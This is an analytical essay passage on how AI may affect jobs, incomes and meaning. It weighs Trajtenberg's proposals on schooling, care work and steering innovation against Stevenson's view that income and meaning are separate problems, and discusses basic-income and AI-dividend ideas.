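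Polling shows signs of the partisan divide that Trajtenberg feared. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats consider AI's risks very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. Some of this gap may exist only because a Republican is president. But if AI harms graduates in office jobs most, its losers will be more Democratic than the factory workers who lost out to robots, and their discontent may push politics in a different direction.

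### Losers who can no longer press their claims

Trajtenberg assumes that angry citizens have enough power to make governments act. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, asks what happens if AI takes that power away. He argues that the rich have historically depended on other people's work, and a country's economic and military strength on its population. This gave elites a reason to accept public education and other egalitarian reforms. Very capable AI and humanoid robots would remove that reason, and elites would have no incentive to support a basic income for displaced workers. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

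Brynjolfsson (2022) makes a milder version of the argument. Workers lose economic and political bargaining power when machines substitute for them, but keep the power to insist on a share of the gains when machines extend what they can do.

People can lose their jobs and still have influence. Politicians court pensioners, for example, who do no paid work. But pensioners' influence depends on everyone accepting the results of elections, and Carvalho doubts that democratic institutions would survive once elites no longer needed the rest of the population. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that he didn't think liberal democracy was possible if 50 to 70 percent of people became jobless and felt dispensable.

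Francois expected people to keep the "almost political" work of setting machines' goals, but a few people could do all of it, so it wouldn't guarantee most people any influence either. If Carvalho is right, workers have to secure their share while employers still need them.

### Schools and care work

Trajtenberg thinks trying to slow technology down is silly and futile. He wants governments to help more people benefit from it, starting with schools. The current "factory model", with its uniform, government-set curriculum, grew out of reforms in Prussia in the late eighteenth century. It raised the average British adult's schooling from less than one year in 1870 to more than 13 today. But its main purpose is to transmit knowledge, which pupils can now look up for themselves.

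He would have schools teach three types of skill instead: analytical and creative skills, such as critical thinking; interpersonal skills, such as communication; and emotional skills, such as empathy and coping with stress. He also wants much more investment in children under six, because skills missed at that age are hard to acquire later. He wants schools to experiment more and researchers to study the results.

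The case for these particular skills is weak. Trajtenberg compiled them from three online lists, by UNICEF, a job-search site and a site about online colleges, and AI has since become very good at many of the analytical ones. The proposal would also work too slowly to help a 55-year-old who loses a job now, since a child who benefits from better preschool in 2027 won't start work until the 2040s.

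His second proposal would work faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the United States would add 9.8 million jobs between 2014 and 2024, 3.8 million of them in health care and social assistance. If anything, the forecast for that sector was too low, as its employment grew from about 18 million to more than 22 million. Many of these jobs require little training and pay badly. Trajtenberg wants to turn them into professions by setting academic standards. People who look after toddlers, for example, might need a degree covering psychology and brain development, and could then use AI to test children for learning disabilities.

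His model is American nursing. In 1946, he writes, nurses earned a third as much as women in the garment industry. The Nurse Training Act of 1964 made nursing a profession "requiring an academic degree", and nurses' pay and status rose.

His account of this history is shaky. His own footnote puts nurses' pay at about a dollar an hour in 1946. Garment workers earning three times as much would have made about three dollars an hour, but American factory workers averaged little more than one. The 1964 Act provided federal money to build and improve nursing schools, including hospital schools that awarded diplomas, and loans for their students, but it didn't require degrees. States decide who may practice, and people can still become registered nurses with a two-year associate degree. Nursing did rise over the following decades, but its history supports paying for training much more than making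 degrees compulsory.

The difference matters because compulsory degrees keep people out. Expertise pays well largely because it is scarce. Acemoglu and colleagues compare school crossing guards, who earn about $40,000 a year after a few days' training, with air traffic controllers, who earn about $145,000 after years of training. A degree requirement would raise carers' pay partly by making carers scarcer, and it would exclude many of the displaced workers Trajtenberg wants to help.

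Acemoglu and colleagues recommend looser licensing, citing research that finds licensing raises prices and has mixed effects on quality at best. With good AI tools, nurse practitioners could do more of what doctors do if doctors' associations stopped resisting it. Governments can also improve care work because they pay for so much of it. In the United States, public insurance covers 43 percent of health spending, and public money covers 92 percent of spending on schools. Governments could pay carers more, though this would cost taxpayers more.

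### Can governments steer technology?

Trajtenberg's third proposal concerns the kinds of innovations that inventors develop. Human-enhancing innovations extend what a person can sense, do or figure out. His examples include AI that helps doctors interpret X-rays and surgical robots that make surgeons more precise. Human-replacing innovations remove the worker, or leave only menial tasks that people do too cheaply to be worth automating.

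He illustrates the human-replacing class with two very different companies. Tesla's new battery factory was "virtually human-free", which reduced employment but greatly raised productivity. Walmart employed more than two million people, but its technology had turned many of them into "unthinking automatons" on very low wages. Tesla became an awkward example in 2018, when Elon Musk admitted that the company had automated too much.

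Radiology is a better test, because two well-informed people classified the same technology differently. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who spoke at the 2017 conference, had said in 2016 that people should stop training as radiologists. Trajtenberg listed medical imaging among the technologies that make better doctors. In 2025 American hospitals were still short of radiologists and were offering more training places than ever, which fits Trajtenberg's view better. But software that reads a scan does a task that a person used to do, whichever class we put it in. The effect on radiologists depended on the rest of their job and on the demand for scans, which doctors may order more often when reading them becomes quicker.

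Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) turn this into a general objection in *The Turing Transformation*, writing that "one person's automation can be another's augmentation". London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorizing the city's streets. Digital maps automated that skill and drivers' wages fell, but almost anyone with a car and a phone could now do similar work.

Their model has two tasks, and production needs equal amounts of both. For example, only skilled workers are good at navigating, while anyone can drive. Suppose one worker is skilled and two are not. The skilled worker does both tasks, produces $100 a day and earns up to that amount, while the other two earn $60 each elsewhere. AI then takes over navigation, and all three drive all day. Driving all day instead of half the day would raise output to $200 per worker, but splitting the tasks between a person and a machine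 is less efficient than having one person do both, so each produces $120. The AI costs $24 per worker, which leaves $96. If firms compete for workers, all three earn about that much.

The skilled worker may lose $4, the others gain $36 each, and total pay rises from at most $220 to $288. But if all three had already been skilled, each one's pay could have fallen from $100 to $96. So the effect of automation depends on whose task it automates and how many people could do the rest of the job but not that task.

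Acemoglu and colleagues accept that ride-hailing helped passengers and newcomers, but they don't call it pro-worker. Between 2000 and 2018, the earnings of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67 to 55 percent of the national average. They think the only technologies that are clearly good for workers are those that create new tasks requiring new expertise, as fiber-optic cabling did for electricians.

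They imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. One guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair, so mechanics' pay falls. A second helps trained mechanics with difficult diagnoses, but also lets beginners compete with veterans. The third retrains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with almost no workers to undercut.

Gans, in *WTF is pro-Worker AI*, finds this standard too strict. Universal schooling made literacy less scarce and so less valuable to those who already had it, yet nobody calls schools bad for workers. He also doubts that anyone can predict which technologies will turn out well. Acemoglu and colleagues partly agree. They praise an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks and criticize the app Amazon uses to manage its delivery drivers, but they guess that the two use similar technology. If so, a government subsidy meant for the assistant might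 end up funding the app.

Their argument about incentives is harder to dismiss. Managers may automate well-paid work even when this lowers productivity, because shareholders then keep more of the profit. In chapter 14 of the 2019 book, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz give another reason to intervene. If governments could redistribute income without cost, they could let inventors pursue whatever raises output most and compensate the losers afterwards. If they can't redistribute income, steering innovation toward technologies that are better for workers may be the next best policy, even if it lowers output somewhat.

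Trajtenberg wasn't sure that steering could work, but thought it worth investigating. Some evidence suggests that the same machines can have different effects. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), Acemoglu says that Japanese, South Korean and to some extent German carmakers redesigned jobs to give workers new tasks when they brought in robots, while American carmakers didn't.

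## Stevenson: income and meaning are separate problems

Trajtenberg's remedies all aim to keep people in good jobs. Stevenson asks what people would lose if the jobs disappeared anyway, and she separates two questions. The income question is whether a society can find a stable and fair way to distribute income. The employment question is whether people can find fulfilling ways to spend their time if robots take their jobs. A monthly payment could replace an accountant's salary without giving the accountant a fulfilling way to spend the day.

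### Economists are surer about the money than about the jobs

In September 2017 a forum at the University of Chicago's business school asked 41 leading economists whether robots and AI were likely to create benefits large enough to compensate workers for lost wages. Stevenson reports that nobody disagreed and 10 percent were uncertain.

But the statement was about whether the gains could compensate the losers, as they could in Sachs's model. Actual compensation depends on politics, and Stevenson finds the record discouraging. Since 1980 the top 1 percent's share of American income had risen from around 10 percent to nearly 20, while the bottom half's share had fallen from 20 percent to 12. These shares are before tax, so they exaggerate the failure of redistribution, though the gap also widened after tax.

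Asked whether robots and AI would substantially increase long-term unemployment, 44 percent of the panel agreed, 26 percent disagreed and 31 percent were uncertain. Yet in 2014, 88 percent of the forum's economists, with answers weighted by confidence, had agreed that automation had not historically reduced American employment.

Stevenson doesn't see a contradiction. People learn new skills and spend their new wealth on new things, which creates jobs over generations, but a worker whose skill has lost its value may find nothing suitable within a few years. The split may also come partly from the wording of the 2017 statement, under which the panel had to assume that job training and labor market institutions would stay the same. An economist who expected governments to improve them could agree with the statement and still not expect more long-term unemployment.

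A newer poll found more doubt, though on a different question. In May 2026 the Chicago panel considered whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. Almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10 percent agreed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026). But more than half expected AI to reduce the earning potential of many high-skilled workers, as Sachs had forecast.

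For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, who gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that scenario, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median economist expected 55 percent of American adults to be in the labor force in 2050, down from 62.6 percent in 2025, and attributed only about half of the fall to AI. So most of these economists don't expect work to disappear, even if machines could apparently do most of it.

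The short-run disruption hasn't yet taken the form Stevenson described, in which people lose their jobs in midlife. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman Sachs expects another year in which firms hire and fire few people. The beginners whom firms aren't hiring have no obvious way to start a career, which is a different problem from losing one.

### Work has been shrinking for generations

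Stevenson thinks economists overstate how stable work has been. Between 1970 and the mid-2010s, average annual working hours fell fairly steadily in France, Germany and Japan, and fell less in Britain and the United States. Rich countries have almost eliminated child labor, and young adults spend longer in education. People live longer and retire earlier than they once did, although retirement ages in many countries have slowly risen again since the late 1990s.

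Hardly anybody calls children and pensioners unemployed. They can live without wages because parents and taxpayers support them. Economic growth made that support affordable, and governments helped organize it through child labor laws and public pensions. Stevenson concludes that less work can be an improvement if people share the income.

This precedent covers only youth and old age, when nobody expects a person to have a job. A 45-year-old without a job is in a different position, even with a pensioner's income.

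Statistics on paid work also leave out much of what people do. When American women took jobs in the 1970s and began buying the clothes and cakes they used to make, recorded work rose partly because making these things had become paid work. Men do less paid work than in the 1960s but more work in total, counting housework and childcare. Stevenson hopes higher incomes will let people choose to spend more time caring for friends and family without pay.

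Losing a job in midlife is harder. People resist starting over, and they resent progress that leaves them with less income and status. Stevenson thinks the income should be easier to restore than the status. She doesn't explain why, but a government can send people money and can't require others to respect them.

German evidence supports her. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, though their daily routine hardly changed. People who retired from a job showed no similar improvement. The most likely explanation is that society expects an unemployed 60-year-old to be working but doesn't expect it of a pensioner.

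### Income raises life satisfaction, but by less and less

In 2025 Stevenson returned to both questions with survey data in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*. She compares life satisfaction in different countries with the logarithm of their GDP per person and finds a correlation of about 0.8. In a logarithmic relationship, equal percentage gains in income add equal amounts of satisfaction, so going from $20,000 to $40,000 adds as much as going from $200,000 to $400,000. The same pattern appears between richer and poorer people within each of the 25 largest countries, and Stevenson finds no income at which it stops.

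Distribution then matters a great deal. Suppose a government moves $1,000 from someone with an income of $200,000 to someone with an income of $20,000. The recipient gains ln(21,000/20,000), or 0.049, which is about ten times the other person's loss of ln(200,000/199,000), or 0.005.

Suppose AI raises these two people's combined income by 10 percent, or $22,000. On the same scale, their total satisfaction rises by 0.10 if the richer person gets all the extra money, by 0.19 if each person's income rises by 10 percent, and by 0.74 if the poorer person gets all the extra money.

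That assumes extra money would make people as happy as surveys find those with higher incomes to be, and it may not. Since the early 1990s, the share of Americans who say they are "very happy" has fallen even as average income has risen. Stevenson thinks one reason may be that the rich received most of the gains. Loneliness may be another. The average time Americans spent with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020, and most of the decline came before the pandemic.

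### Meaning follows a different pattern

Money adds much less to people's sense of meaning. When Gallup asked people in 132 countries whether their lives had an important purpose or meaning, people in poor countries were more likely to say yes. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that this pattern disappears after accounting for religiosity, which is higher in poor countries. So poverty itself probably doesn't give people a sense of meaning, and they needn't lose it as they get richer.

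Japanese has an everyday word, *ikigai*, for whatever makes life worth living, which can be a family, a craft or a faith as well as a job. In 2024 the Japanese government began asking people to rate their ikigai from 0 to 10. People with higher incomes reported somewhat more of it, but the link was much weaker than the link between income and life satisfaction. Volunteering and community activities were more strongly linked to ikigai than income was, though a survey can't show whether volunteering gives people a purpose or having a purpose leads them to volunteer.

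Stevenson also cites research in which low earners felt more purpose after they retired, which suggests that many jobs provide little of it. But pensioners have an income and a respectable place in society, so retirement is close to the best case for life without work.

The University of Michigan, where Stevenson teaches, overstates her evidence in its summary of her recent talks. Ford School's *Stevenson* (2026) presents the negative link between purpose and GDP per person as "effectively dispelling" the idea that work is related to happiness. The link concerns purpose, not happiness, and it disappears after one accounts for religion. GDP per person also doesn't measure how much people work. People in poor countries tend to work longer hours, so one could use the same pattern to argue that work gives life purpose. Stevenson is more careful in her chapter, where she writes that work does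 contribute to meaning, perhaps more for today's knowledge workers than for anyone before them.

### The Engels pause and the washing machine

Stevenson thinks the adjustment could be slow because of two historical episodes. The first is the Engels pause, when British output grew for decades while wages barely rose. She dates it from 1760 to 1840. Robert Allen, the economic historian who coined the term, found the clearest divergence between 1800 and 1840, when output per worker rose by 37 percent and real wages stagnated. On Stevenson's dates, a typical person born at the start of the pause would have finished working before the gains arrived.

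Parliament eventually passed the Factory Act of 1833, which banned factory work for children under nine and required some schooling for older ones. Stevenson thinks AI could produce another pause in wage growth because serving one more customer with an existing model costs almost nothing, so a few firms may capture most of the value before wages rise.

Her other historical example is the arrival of household appliances. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners should have given women more free time, but at first families raised their standards, expecting cleaner houses and more elaborate meals. American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework in 1965, more than mothers and fathers combined did in 2011. Much of this work no longer seemed necessary, and in 1963 Betty Friedan called the resulting emptiness the "problem that has no name". Stevenson expects AI to affect office workers similarly,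 first leading employers to demand more work and more polish, then making workers doubt that their skills still count.

Friedan wanted women to find purpose in education, civic life and creative work, but a great many took paid jobs. Women's labor force participation rose from under a third to 60 percent by the end of the century. This limits the comparison, because office workers won't have that option if AI takes over paid work.

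Paid work also did not clearly make women happier. Their life satisfaction declined over the last few decades, both among mothers with jobs and among mothers at home. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article* that new norms may have required women to succeed both at work and at home.

### What losing a job does to a person

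Marinescu doubts that replacing people's income would be enough. She cites a study by Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter which found that job loss significantly increases mortality. But laid-off workers lose their earnings along with their jobs, so the finding doesn't show how much of the increase comes from losing income and how much from losing the work itself.

She also notes that giving people money doesn't necessarily improve their well-being for long. In the experiment she cites, 1,000 low-income Americans received $1,000 a month for three years. They felt less stressed and had more reliable access to food, but these improvements soon faded. Stevenson's curve therefore doesn't guarantee what effect a transfer will have.

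Stevenson's philosophical objections come from John Danaher's book *Automation and Utopia*. His "severance problem" is that if machines do everything important, people's actions no longer affect the world, and people lose their sense of achievement. His "agency problem" is that people then have fewer chances to contribute something valuable to others.

Marinescu answers that attitude matters more than the job itself. Her example is Hirayama, the hero of Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets in Tokyo and takes great satisfaction in doing it well. But those toilets need cleaning, and his dedication would look rather sad if a machine had already cleaned them.

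Comparisons between countries can't settle this, because countries differ in too many ways besides work. An experiment can hold income constant. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), by Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley, Gregory Lane and Fatima Zahra, reports an experiment with 745 people in refugee camps in Bangladesh. Participants were randomly assigned to a control group, weekly cash, or a job that paid the same amount. The job improved psychological and social well-being substantially more than the cash alone.

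The result is hard to reconcile with the Michigan summary because work helped these people in a way that money didn't. But they were very poor and had few other things to do, so a job may have meant more to them than it would to someone with hobbies, friends and a car.

The researchers also offered those with jobs the chance to keep working for a while without pay, and 66 percent were willing. This supports Stevenson's view that income and meaning are separate problems. Most of these workers didn't need a wage to get what they valued from their work, so unpaid work might provide it too.

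### Taxing AI and sharing the proceeds

Stevenson's current proposals mostly address the income problem. She wants lower taxes on workers and higher taxes on capital such as AI. In her view, what matters is whether a machine can do a task for less than a person would accept, not whether it can do the task at all.

Suppose a worker would do a task for $20, but taxes raise the employer's cost to $25. If a machine can do the task for $22, the employer will buy the machine. Without the tax, the employer would keep the worker. But if the machine cost $10, the employer would buy it even without the tax, so cutting the tax protects workers only while machines cost more than the workers' pay.

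Her second proposal is a digital dividend. Governments would tax the use of data and the "rents" of highly profitable AI firms, then pay the money out regularly, much as Alaska shares its oil revenue with residents. Rents are returns above the minimum that would have persuaded investors to invest. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) explain that taxing rents doesn't reduce efficiency, whereas taxing the normal return on capital does. This favors taxing rents over taxing AI investment in general, provided that officials can tell rents from the normal return on a risky investment.

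For now, a dividend would be small. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public fund that would own half of the largest AI companies, a stake that LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* values at $7 trillion. If the fund paid out 5 percent a year, each American would get about $1,000, which would help but not replace a salary. In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, Nayebi (2025) calculates that AI would have to be five to six times as productive as existing automation for its profits to fund a basic income worth 11 percent of GDP, or a little over $10,000 per American today.

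Goolsbee and Furman, who like Stevenson had advised Barack Obama, both argue against a basic income in the 2019 book. Goolsbee (2019), in *Public Policy in an AI Economy*, expects many low-wage workers to quit if they can live without working, and says that spreading a fixed budget across everyone takes money from the very poor. He also doubts that a rich country would refuse to help sick people who had gambled away their payments, so he expects it would also end up paying for a safety net. Furman (2019), in *Should We Be Reassured*, thinks replacing existing programs with equal payments would make the distribution of income worse, and prefers training and help with finding jobs.

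Much of this applies to a basic income that replaces other benefits. If new taxes fund Stevenson's dividend and existing benefits stay in place, the poor lose nothing. Her own use of logarithms still supports Furman's preference for targeting, because it implies that a dollar helps someone on $20,000 about ten times as much as someone on $200,000.

Goolsbee's worry that people would quit their jobs has some support. In the experiment with $1,000 a month, recipients worked roughly one to two hours a week less than the comparison group. But he concedes that separating income from work might be an advantage if AI had already caused high unemployment. A dividend tied to AI profits could suit both situations, because it could stay small while jobs are plentiful and grow if machines replace more people.

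A dividend doesn't settle the employment question, which the public seems to care about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 57.1 percent of the public supported a job guarantee and 47.9 percent a basic income. Only 13.7 percent of economists supported the job guarantee, while 71.8 percent favored retraining. Democracy's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* sides with the public and rejects basic income in favor of policies that create jobs and other ways to contribute. But a guaranteed job could have Danaher's severance problem if everyone knew that a machine would do it better.

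Stevenson would rather give more recognition and resources to roles that people already value outside the job market, such as parent, caregiver, coach and volunteer. Danaher's objection applies less to these roles, because a child or a sick friend may want a particular person's company whatever machines can do. She doesn't explain how a government could raise the roles' status. Trajtenberg's plan to professionalize care work is one way, but it would turn some of them into jobs.
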